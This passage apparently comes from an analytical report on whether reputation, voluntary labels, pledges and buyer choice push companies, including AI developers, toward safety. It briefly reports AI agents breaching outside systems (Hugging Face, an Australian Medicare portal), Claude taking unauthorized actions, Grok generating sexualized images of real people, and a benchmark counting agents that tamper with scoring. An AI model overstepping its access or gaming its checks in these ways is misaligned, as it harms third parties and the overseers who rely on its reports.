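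Subtracting them leaves a reputational penalty of about $89 billion, but the share price recovered fully within two months. Facebook's monthly users rose from 2.20 billion in early 2018 to 2.38 billion a year later, and advertisers kept buying ads. Users were the people harmed, so the pattern predicts heavy punishment. But leaving was hard for them because their friends were on Facebook, and they paid nothing to use it. The paying customers were advertisers, who still received the service they paid for.

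Facebook's share price fell again in July 2018, by 19% in a day, after it forecast slower growth and higher costs, including for security. By the end of that year, it had tripled the number of people working on safety and security to about 30,000. It had begun this expansion before the Cambridge Analytica story, under political pressure over Russian interference in elections. Public anger may thus have helped to increase spending on safety, but investors did not reward it.

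In the summer of 2020, more than 1,000 advertisers, including Unilever and Coca-Cola, paused their spending on Facebook to protest hate speech there. These were paying customers, acting partly on behalf of others. But Facebook had over nine million advertisers, and the largest hundred accounted for only 16% of its revenue. Small businesses had few substitutes for its ads, and most of them never joined the boycott.

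Equifax, an American credit bureau, collects financial records on individuals and sells reports about them, mainly to banks and other lenders. In 2017, attackers used a flaw that the company had failed to patch and stole data on about 147 million people, including their Social Security numbers. Most of these people had never chosen to deal with Equifax and could not take their records elsewhere.

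Equifax's market value fell by about $6 billion in the six trading days after it disclosed its data breach. By spring 2019, the company had counted about $1.4 billion in costs from the breach, and subtracting these from the fall leaves a reputational penalty of $4.6 billion. A year after the breach, however, its market value was less than $1 billion below its earlier level. The company had still done worse than the market, and its revenue growth slowed from 7% in 2017 to 1% in 2018. If the breach caused the whole slowdown, it cost Equifax about $200 million of sales in 2018. Some lenders evidently delayed new business, but they did not leave in large numbers.

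Equifax then spent heavily on security, including new computer systems. Legal pressure also contributed, since its settlement with the people affected required it to spend at least $1 billion on data security over five years.

*Hacking corporate reputations* (Akey, Lewellen and colleagues, 2026) found smaller losses across many companies, with share prices falling by 1% to 1.5% around both data breaches and 2,700 other damaging events. After breaches, companies improved their computer security. They also gave an extra $1.85 million a year to charity for four years, and those with large government contracts increased their political donations. So some of what companies spend in response to a damaged reputation goes to repairing the reputation rather than fixing the original fault.

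### When discipline worked

The video-call company Zoom reacted quickly to customer pressure. In early 2020, strangers broke into online classes and meetings to shout abuse or show pornography. Zoom had also advertised calls as end-to-end encrypted, meaning that even the company could not listen in, but researchers found that they were not. New York City told its schools to stop using the service, and SpaceX banned it. Zoom's share price fell by about a quarter between late March and April 7.

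On April 1, Zoom stopped work on new features for 90 days and moved its engineers to security and privacy. Within days, it turned on passwords and waiting rooms by default for many users. New York's schools returned to Zoom in May, and the company offered end-to-end encryption in October. Zoom's share price roughly doubled within a year, though the pandemic explains much more of that than better security does.

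Zoom froze new features in the middle of a race for customers, when doing so could have been very expensive and before any regulator had punished the company. The FTC case ended in November 2020 without a fine, and an $85 million settlement with users followed in 2021. Conditions were nearly ideal for reputational pressure to work. Every customer could see an intruder in a meeting, had a selfish reason to care, and could set up an alternative from Microsoft or Google in minutes.

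Campaigners have also used reputation to help people who were not customers. In the 1990s, activists publicized low pay at Indonesian factories that supplied brands such as Nike and Adidas. The economists Ann Harrison and Jason Scorse later found that the campaigns led to large real wage increases at the targeted factories without significant job losses overall, although profits fell and some smaller plants closed. Shoppers gained nothing, but they could easily switch brands, and the fault was easy to describe and fairly cheap to fix.

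### Grok's image scandal

From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days, including some of children. Most of the victims were third parties who had not asked Grok for anything. The harm to them was especially visible because the model was identifiable and victims could speak for themselves.

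The commercial penalty is hard to find. On January 6, 2026, during the scandal, xAI announced it had raised $20 billion, more than its $15 billion target. The research firm Apptopia estimated that Grok's share of US chatbot use rose from 14% in December to nearly 18% in January. In February, SpaceX bought xAI in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion.

None of these figures measures the effect of reputation alone. Investors had probably agreed to most of the funding before the scandal, and Musk controlled both companies in the SpaceX deal, so independent parties did not set the price. Grok might also have grown faster without the scandal. Still, the January figures show no large loss of users, which they should have if one had occurred.

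Governments acted faster than customers. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and authorities in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations. In mid-January, X said it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes. The threat of blocked markets and fines explains this better than lost subscriptions do. Fines would count as legal costs, so even a large fall in xAI's value would not by itself have shown that customers cared.

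### OpenAI's lawsuits and agent incidents

OpenAI is accused of harming its own users as well as third parties. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued the company. OpenAI added parental controls in September. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August and 800 million by October, when an employee share sale valued the company at $500 billion, up from $300 billion in March.

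This fits poorly with the idea that markets punish harm to customers. Most ChatGPT users probably did not think they were in danger, so a tragedy involving another user gave them little information about the product they would get. Customers react most strongly to faults they expect to encounter. A chatbot that gave every user wrong figures would probably lose more business than one that did terrible harm to a few.

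Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. Any damages would be a legal cost, separate from the reputational penalty, which would be the revenue OpenAI loses when parents, schools and other customers cancel subscriptions and when it has to offer discounts to win back sales.

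The lawsuits may do little extra harm to OpenAI's reputation. Mays Business School's *Understanding the Real Impact of Securities Litigation on Corporate Reputation* (2025) describes research on shareholder lawsuits which found that the damage comes from the misconduct rather than the litigation. By October 2026, customers had been reading about similar allegations for over a year, but new evidence from the states could still change their minds.

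OpenAI's agents have mainly harmed outsiders. Besides the July intrusion at Hugging Face, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026).

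It is too early to compare OpenAI's sales a year after these events. A drop might also have other causes, since some users had already left in early 2026 over a contract with the US military, and rivals have released strong models since. The best evidence of discipline so far is OpenAI's spending on monitoring and delayed training after the Hugging Face breach. Concern for its reputation may have prompted this, but so might fear of regulation or the wish to keep control of its own systems.

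The Australian case also shows a problem with relying on reputational penalties. The people affected by an agent's mistake may not know about it unless the developer tells them. The more customers a developer expects to lose by admitting an incident, the stronger its reason to keep quiet.

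## How long voluntary labels and pledges last

Customers learn about a company's safety from a scandal only after something has gone wrong, and sometimes not even then. Voluntary labels and public pledges are supposed to help them learn earlier. Buyers cannot test a product's wiring or a website's honesty themselves, but they can look for a seal that a company may use only after passing a test. In the condition for cutting safety work, a good label raises *q*, the chance that poor safety comes to light.

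### How a label works

A voluntary label needs a standard, someone to check that members meet it, fees or other money to pay for the checks, and a penalty for members that break the rules. Members can leave, which limits how strict the label can be.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, gives a simple test of whether a seal tells buyers anything:

$$P(s \mid t) > P(s \mid \text{not } t)$$

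A seal is evidence that a company is trustworthy only if trustworthy companies display it more often than others do. Suppose half of all companies are trustworthy, and 60% of those display the seal, compared with 20% of the rest. A buyer who sees the seal can then be 75% sure that the company is trustworthy. If 60% of both groups display it, the buyer can be only 50% sure, the same as before seeing it.

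Whether careless companies join depends on the checks. Suppose a label brings a company *V* a year in extra profit, and meeting the standard costs *C* a year. If the checker catches and expels a cheating member with probability *q* before the year's benefits arrive, meeting the standard pays only if

$$qV \ge C$$

If a label is worth $10 million and meeting its standard costs $4 million, a company that ignores the standard must face at least a 40% chance of expulsion, or it will profit more than one that complies. If nobody checks, a company that joins and ignores the standard gains $10 million, while one that meets it gains only $6 million.

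Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, describes three problems with self-regulation: weak companies join to hide among better ones (adverse selection), members stop trying once they have joined (moral hazard), and companies that do nothing benefit from the industry's improved reputation (free riding).

Fees can make these problems worse, because certifiers usually get their income from the companies they check. Edelman argues in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that a certifier has little reason to write tough rules if it is paid for each seal it grants and earns nothing for turning an applicant away.

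### A privacy seal that marked the worse websites

TRUSTe, founded in the 1990s, sold seals to websites that met its privacy rules. In 1999 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) endorsed such seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation. Edelman used tests by a company called SiteAdvisor to check how TRUSTe's members behaved. SiteAdvisor's software entered a different email address into each web form to see how much junk mail followed, and installed downloads on separate virtual computers to look for spyware.

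Edelman found that among roughly half a million popular sites, 5.4% of those with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of those without one. The difference remained when he controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he compared only sites that offered downloads or asked for an email address.

TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year and had revoked two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

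TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings. It replied that 12% of applicants failed on average, and that every successful one had to change its policies, practices or website first. The two sides also applied different standards. SiteAdvisor, whose advisory board included Edelman, marked sites down for sending a lot of email, which TRUSTe's rules allowed. But visitors who saw the seal probably took it as a sign of general honesty. In 2014, TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle FTC charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it claimed to carry out.

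TRUSTe's seal seems to have become less reliable over time. None of the 28 sites it had certified by January 1998 was untrustworthy. Among all members, not only popular ones, the untrustworthy share was 1.8% in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. Edelman attributes this to users learning slowly, which let dubious sites exploit the good reputation that respectable early members had given the seal. The trend is less certain than the comparison with uncertified sites, because he judged early members by how they behaved years later, and bad sites that had closed by then may be missing from the early figures.

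The rival BBBOnLine Privacy seal program examined its applicants more carefully. Only three of its 287 members in the sample were untrustworthy, but with so few members, its advantage over other sites was not statistically significant. Its reviews were slow, few companies took part, and BBBOnLine eventually closed the program to new applicants, while TRUSTe continued to sell seals.

### Chemical companies that graded themselves

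The American chemical industry started a program called Responsible Care in 1989 to repair its reputation. Five years earlier, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Favorable opinion of the industry in the United States fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s, and most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. The industry's trade association therefore required all of its roughly 180 members to adopt a common set of codes.

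The codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limit on pollution. Members graded their own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

King and Lenox compared the toxic emissions of members and other chemical companies up to 1996. Companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business were more likely to be members. They found no sign that membership led companies to clean up faster. In some comparisons members improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was not significant once they controlled for lasting differences between companies. Emissions fell by nearly half across the industry, so the association could point to real progress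 even if its program had done little to cause it. Members may have reported their emissions more honestly than non-members, which would distort the comparison.

The nuclear industry's program worked better, probably because a regulator backed it. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects its members' plants. According to King and Lenox, the institute had twice passed its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

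Responsible Care later became stricter, with mandatory compliance and auditing, according to Chemical Processing. King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox contributed directly to the improvement. This is a good example of outsiders using evidence to strengthen a weak label, but they had that evidence because American law requires factories to report their toxic emissions.

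### A gas-powered alarm clock

Energy Star is a US government label for products that use little energy. Between June 2009 and March 2010, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, set up four fictitious companies and applied for certification of 20 products that did not exist. The Day's *GAO gets Energy Star approval for phony products* reports that officials approved 15, rejected two and did not respond on the other three. The approved products included a gas-powered alarm clock, and real companies asked to buy two of the fakes.

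The Environmental Protection Agency, which ran the label with the Energy Department, defended it by citing self-policing and its own tests of products already on sale, according to Green Building Advisor. An official added that the fake products could not harm consumers because they did not exist. Self-policing can work for real products, since a manufacturer can buy a rival's refrigerator and measure its electricity use. Waters (2010), in *Energy Star program is under fire*, reports that labelled products cut consumers' bills by as much as $17 billion the previous year. A label with hardly any checks at the start can evidently still be useful if most applicants are honest and cheating is easy to measure.

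GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) embarrassed the government into requiring manufacturers to get certification from an independent body, starting in 2011. A senator had requested the investigation at a time when the government was spending about $300 million on rebates for efficient products, and customers had not demanded the change. Rivals' tests would do less to protect a similar label for AI misuse safeguards, because no instrument can measure how well a model resists helping with a bioweapon.

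### When members or checkers leave

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance failed because its members left. Members promised to bring their lending into line with net-zero carbon emissions by 2050. The alliance began in 2021 and had nearly 150 members at its peak (AFP, *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations*, 2025). Large banks began to leave after Donald Trump won the US presidential election in November 2024. Singapore Law Watch attributes the departures to fear of antitrust lawsuits, since some American lawmakers alleged that membership broke competition law.

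The alliance tried to keep its members by asking less of them. In April 2025 it gave banks more flexibility over their climate targets, according to Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025). The departures continued, and on October 3 the remaining members voted to close the alliance. A similar group for asset managers suspended its work in January 2025, after BlackRock left. In October it stopped asking members to commit to net zero by 2050, as Bloomberg reports in *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025).

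Competition law was a problem for Responsible Care too, because it limits how far companies may punish each other for breaking a joint agreement. An industry that wants to enforce its own safety pledge may therefore need the government's permission.

The US Cyber Trust Mark program lost its lead company before shoppers could make much use of the label. The White House (2025) launched the mark in January 2025 to show which internet-connected devices, such as baby monitors, met cybersecurity standards. The testing company UL Solutions was to lead the program. In June, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) paused the program because of UL's joint venture with a Chinese firm and its testing sites in China, and Neenan (2026) reports that UL stepped down in December. The FCC (2026) chose a new leader, the ioXt Alliance, in April 2026, but had not yet finalized how the program would work.

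### What held up the labels that lasted

The electrical safety mark of Underwriters Laboratories (UL) has survived for more than a century. William Merrill, an electrical engineer, founded UL in Chicago in 1894 with the support of fire insurers. Manufacturers pay UL to test their products, just as websites paid TRUSTe, so charging the companies being evaluated does not always ruin a label. UL differed from TRUSTe because insurers lost money when a badly made lamp burned down a house, which gave them a strong reason to complain about careless approvals, and they knew enough to notice them. UL also inspects factories after it has approved a product.

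The law now supports the UL mark too, because many local electrical codes and federal workplace rules require equipment that a recognized laboratory has tested. A manufacturer can switch from UL to a competing laboratory, but for many products it cannot skip testing altogether.

Organic food is a harder test because shoppers cannot tell from the taste how it was grown. Farmers' groups began certifying organic food in the 1970s under rules that varied from place to place. In 1990 Congress ordered a national standard, which took effect in 2002. Most American farms that sell food as organic now need an annual inspection by an accredited certifier, which they too pay for, and false labelling can bring fines.

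Americans bought more than $70 billion of organic products in 2024, so many people will keep paying extra for a quality they cannot check. This market is reasonable evidence that reputation can work, but the law defines "organic," and even so the checks can fail for years. Between 2010 and 2017, Missouri farmer Randy Constant sold about $142 million of grain as organic, most of it falsely, and he later received a ten-year prison sentence. Many shoppers also believe that organic food is healthier for them, while safety work that protects third parties mostly offers buyers no such private benefit.

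### What AI companies promised governments

AI developers have relied more on pledges than on labels. In July 2023, seven of them promised the White House that they would, among other things, test models before release and protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). Others joined later, bringing the total to 16.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI got the highest score, 83%, and Apple the lowest, 13%. The average was just over 50%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, each scored at least 60%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero.

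A company that scored zero may still have kept its word, because it could have good security and keep the details private. The commitments were also often too vague to show what would count as compliance, and nobody had set up a way to monitor them or inform the public about them. After two years, customers who wanted to reward companies for keeping their promises could not reliably tell which ones had.

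The commitments companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 were more specific. Sixteen companies signed at first and four later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025 that set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

By the end of 2025, the evaluation group METR had counted 12 companies with published frameworks. xAI had published only a draft by the February deadline and released the final version in August, about three months after its own target date. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025, weeks before it published the model's main safety document. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, but the agreement contained no penalty.

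Under the Seoul commitments, publishing a framework costs a developer much less than giving up a model. A developer does not have to give one up until it has a model too dangerous to release, so full compliance in the early years is weak evidence about what companies will do later.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had made a similar promise before Seoul. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. It committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet the safeguards for the relevant level. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, called this commitment perhaps "the most notable aspect" of the policy.

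The company loosened several details over the next two years. In 2024, after finishing a round of tests three days late, it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before reaching the one below. In May 2025, the month it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it excluded theft by all sophisticated insiders from what ASL-3 security had to prevent. It said so few employees could steal a model that they hardly affected the risk. Other changes made the policy stricter, such as a new threshold for models that speed up AI research. The promise to pause remained in place until February 24, 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the whole policy.

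| | September 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic would hold back | Whenever its safeguards fell behind its models | In two situations that depend on its rivals |
| If rivals are careless | Their dangerous models do not excuse Anthropic's own | Anthropic will not promise to meet the strictest standards alone |
| Safeguards for future models | Required before training goes further | Public goals, "not hard commitments" |
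| Public reporting on risk | Summaries of test results | Risk reports every three to six months, with outside review of some |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a clear lead over every rival, or if all its relevant rivals have strong safety measures and it does not. Neither promise applies in a close race where at least one relevant rival has weak safety measures, which is when the pressure to cut safety work is greatest.

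Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Governments had moved slowly. The strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone, and Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible". The company argued that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. According to Firstpost, Anthropic also told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of regulation.

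The argument about pausing alone is plausible, and it matches the models in which one developer's restraint only partly slows its rivals. But Anthropic had rivals in 2023, and it deliberately wrote the first policy so that their behavior could not be used as an excuse. In 2026 it also acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". The rewrite is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, although those let each company choose its own thresholds.

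The timing makes commercial sense, because a conditional promise costs little until the condition is close. In a hypothetical case, keeping a promise to pause would cost a developer $10 billion, breaking it during a dangerous episode would cost $3 billion in lost trust, and rewriting it a year earlier would cost $500 million. The developer would do best commercially to collect the goodwill while the promise costs little, then rewrite it early. This incentive exists whether or not Anthropic planned the timing.

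Anthropic says its old policy pushed it to build better classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. These classifiers are meant to protect third parties, and Anthropic describes their cost as reasonable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that such policies also became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

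The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that, after the change, many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and some considered every developer's safety promises worthless. Many expected the company to keep making some effort on safety, as long as it did not interfere much with business plans. On November 18, 2026, shortly before Anthropic's planned share listing, a group of prominent critics attacked its safety branding in a statement announced in the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026).

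Yet Anthropic held back several times in the months after it dropped the promise. It had clarified in April that it could still pause whenever it saw fit (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) describes one such pause, reported in September. In November, its chief executive, Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model follows its developer's intentions). He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

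So a company can continue the conduct it pledged after the pledge ends. These delays probably cost the company more than anything the old promise is known to have forced on it. They also suit a firm that wants investors and critics to trust it, though outsiders cannot tell how much that mattered. But the pledge also made the company's conduct more predictable. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit for AI standards, told Fortune (2026) after the September pause that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" and "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". When a company pauses at its own discretion, its rivals cannot plan around the pause because it could end the next month.

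### Safety grades for developers

A developer cannot withdraw from an outside rating, as it can from a voluntary label. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asks a panel of experts to grade developers on a range of safety practices. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scores how well developers manage risk. Neither charges the companies for a rating.

| Developer | Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | SaferAI, July 2025 |
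|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 35% |
| OpenAI | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | 20% |
| Meta | D | 22% |
| xAI | D | 18% |

The Future of Life Institute's panel gave no developer a grade above D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The two organizations agree on which developers lead but disagree about Google DeepMind and Meta, which suggests that even specialists find safety hard to judge from outside. Both rely heavily on what developers publish, so a company can raise its grade by writing a better policy without changing how it trains its models.

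There is some evidence that developers' safety policies and their ratings change together. SaferAI gave xAI zero in 2024 and 18% in 2025, after xAI published its draft framework. But xAI had also promised that framework in Seoul, so the bad grade may not have been why xAI published it. When Anthropic made its policy less precise in October 2024, SaferAI cut the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5. Anthropic loosened the policy again the following spring and, less than a year after that, dropped its promise to pause.

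An effect on sales is even harder to find. Anthropic has the best grades and has grown very quickly, but it also sells some of the best coding models, which would be enough to explain the growth. xAI has poor grades, yet Grok gained users during its image scandal. UL's mark became powerful because fire insurers had money at stake and could refuse to cover untested equipment. Safety grades could work similarly if insurers or large customers wrote them into contracts, but there is little sign so far that they do.

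## What buyers of AI reward

Developers would not need outside grades if their customers already preferred safer models. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, thinks business customers do. She explained in a CNBC interview why a focus on reliability and safety suited them. Stellar Moments' *How Anthropic Turned Safety into a Business Advantage* (2026) sums up the argument as safety being the product rather than a sacrifice.

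The argument is hard to dismiss because no customer asks for a less safe model. A company that lets an AI agent issue refunds or edit its code bears much of the cost of any mistake, so it is in the company's own interest to pay for a careful agent.

Customers may even pay for the safety of third parties without meaning to. Fortune (2026) noted in January that many of the steps Anthropic had taken against catastrophic risks also made its models more reliable and controllable, which most businesses value. If the same training method achieves both, customers' spending also helps protect people who aren't customers. Kahn credited the company's focus on safety with helping it win over big business in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*.

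But buyers choose between whole products, and safety is only one feature. A company that would never ask for a less safe model may still pick one because it costs a third as much or refuses fewer requests.

Anthropic has told investors that its reputation affects its sales. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports a warning in the company's October prospectus that its dispute with the Pentagon, in which Anthropic insisted on safety limits, could cause "significant reputational harm". Customers might then delay or forgo purchases, or demand extra protections in their contracts. Lawyers write such warnings to cover anything that might go wrong, so this one is weak evidence of how many customers would leave.

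### What people say they would pay

In a 2022 study, the political scientists Pascal König, Stefan Wurster and Markus Siewert asked more than 1,000 people in Germany to choose between imaginary AI assistants. The assistants differed in price and other features, so the choices showed roughly how much people valued each feature. People preferred an assistant that could explain itself, but a small price increase was enough to outweigh that preference. They hardly cared how much energy the assistant used.

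Energy use is the closest thing in the experiment to third-party safety, because the harm from emissions falls mostly on others. But people might care more about a model that helps terrorists than about emissions, so we can't assume the result applies to third-party safety in general.

Buyers seem keener to protect themselves. In 2020, Shane Johnson and colleagues ran a similar experiment with about 3,000 people in Britain, using devices such as security cameras and smart televisions. Participants were willing to pay more for a device with a security label, and they valued security about as highly as extra functions.

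People tend to be more generous in hypothetical choices, where they spend no money. Janice Tsai and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University had shoppers spend real money through a search engine that displayed each store's privacy rating. The shoppers paid about 60 cents, or 4%, more on a purchase of about $15 to buy from a store with better privacy. If 50 million people with a $20 monthly AI subscription paid 4% more for safety, they would contribute $480 million a year. That is a useful sum, but the result may not apply to AI safety, because the shoppers were paying for their own privacy and could easily see the ratings.

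People accept less to give up other people's privacy than their own. In 2014, the economists Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker studied 3,108 undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They offered some of the students a pizza for their friends' email addresses. The offer made students much more willing to give genuine addresses, including students who had said they cared about privacy.

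People aren't always careful with AI, even when it's in their own interest. The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for a 2025 report, and 70% thought AI needed regulation. Yet about two thirds of the employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its answers without checking them. Customers who don't check will be slow to notice that one model is more accurate than another.

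### The campaign to leave ChatGPT

In early 2026, many consumers did act on a concern that went beyond their own safety. On February 27, OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks, hours after the government had moved against Anthropic for refusing to drop its limits on military use. Critics feared that OpenAI's models would help with mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, neither of which would make ChatGPT worse at everyday tasks such as writing an email.

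According to the analytics firm Sensor Tower, Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on February 28 as on the day before, and downloads fell by 13%. Downloads of Anthropic's Claude rose by 51% that day, and the app reached the top of Apple's US chart of free apps. Within days, the organizers of a campaign called QuitGPT said more than 1.5 million people had taken part.

OpenAI changed the contract within days. Sam Altman, its chief executive, admitted that the rushed deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and the company added language against the deliberate surveillance of Americans. Its own employees had also objected, so the change cannot be credited to customers alone. Still, this is one of the best examples of public pressure leading an AI developer to protect third parties.

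The campaign posed little financial threat to OpenAI. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users at the time, so the campaign's 1.5 million participants amounted to about one in 600. Some had only shared a message or signed a pledge. If all 1.5 million had cancelled a $20 monthly subscription, OpenAI would have lost $360 million a year, less than 3% of its 2025 revenue. Other users may have left without joining the campaign.

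A jump in daily uninstalls is also weak evidence of how long people stayed away. Anthropic said in late March that Claude's paid subscriptions had more than doubled since the start of the year, so at least some of the shift lasted beyond the news coverage. But the company had also been advertising heavily and had released popular tools for coding and office work, which may explain part of the growth. Leaving ChatGPT that spring was also an unusually easy way to protest, because users could find an equally capable assistant in minutes at about the same price.

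### Why companies choose a supplier

Business customers bring in most of Anthropic's revenue, and the results of surveys about their motives vary with the question asked. In 2024, the investment firm Menlo Ventures asked 600 American managers who buy technology for their companies why they switched AI models. The most common reason was security and safety (46%), followed by price (44%) and performance (42%).

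That result is weaker evidence of demand for third-party safety than it looks. "Security and safety" covers everything from leaked files to bioweapons, and a manager who buys technology is probably thinking of leaked files. The four-point gap between the top answer and the third could easily be due to chance. Menlo also invests in Anthropic, which benefits if people believe that buyers reward safety.

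A smaller Menlo survey of 150 technical leaders in mid-2025 found that performance mattered most. Only 11% had changed suppliers in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier, so customers like these are unlikely to leave even after a scandal.

Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April, according to data from the corporate spending company Ramp. The timing is consistent with buyers rewarding Anthropic's stand against the Pentagon, but the popularity of its coding tools explains it at least as well.

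By June, buyers were complaining about the cost. One AI consultant told Axios about a client who had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. Matt Rogers, who runs the food-recycling company Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential" and said some open models were as good.

Anthropic's growth then slowed over the summer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes this mainly to the quality of Anthropic's models compared with OpenAI's, and mentions data retention issues with Claude Fable. These are one commentator's explanations, and they include one customer safety issue, data retention, but not misuse safeguards or loss of control.

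### Cheap models from China

Some American companies have already moved part of their work to cheaper models, including open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download, adapt and run. Many of the best open-weight models come from China. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published an investigation into the use of Chinese models. The committees concluded that the main reasons for adoption were cost, customization and performance close to the frontier, and that American developers offered no competitive open-weight alternative.

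The committees examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that they used the models for customer assistance, coding and inventory. Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, praised Qwen in 2025 as good, fast and cheap.

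DoorDash told the committees it had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models on which it had spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs. That threshold is low, so the number is better evidence that such models are easy to adopt than that DoorDash depends on them. However, DoorDash estimated that replacing one model it had built into a larger system could take six months.

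The companies showed some concern for safety. Airbnb keeps its Qwen models on servers in the United States, and the committees accept that this substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China, which protects Airbnb and its users. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the committees called the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive" and did not accuse them of breaking any law.

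Free models also don't earn the price premium that keeps sellers honest in Klein and Leffler's theory. Airbnb and DoorDash have paid the Chinese developers nothing, so they have no payments to withdraw. Alibaba may still care about its reputation, since it sells cloud computing and other paid services, but it would lose little directly if Airbnb stopped using Qwen.

The committee chairmen compare the trend to the spread of telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A congressional committee warned in 2012 that this equipment threatened American networks. Carriers, most of them small and rural, kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Removing it later cost taxpayers billions of dollars. The chairmen want public support for American models, so they have a reason to stress the danger. Even so, the history shows that a public warning can have little effect when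 buyers save money and most of the risk falls on the country as a whole.

The committees also warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss. If so, a company comparing models can judge them by little except price and performance.

### Whether use follows safety scores

Better tests might change what buyers choose. On December 1, 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how models behave on 17 safety benchmarks. It includes a measure of how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the method. Each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a line it should respect.

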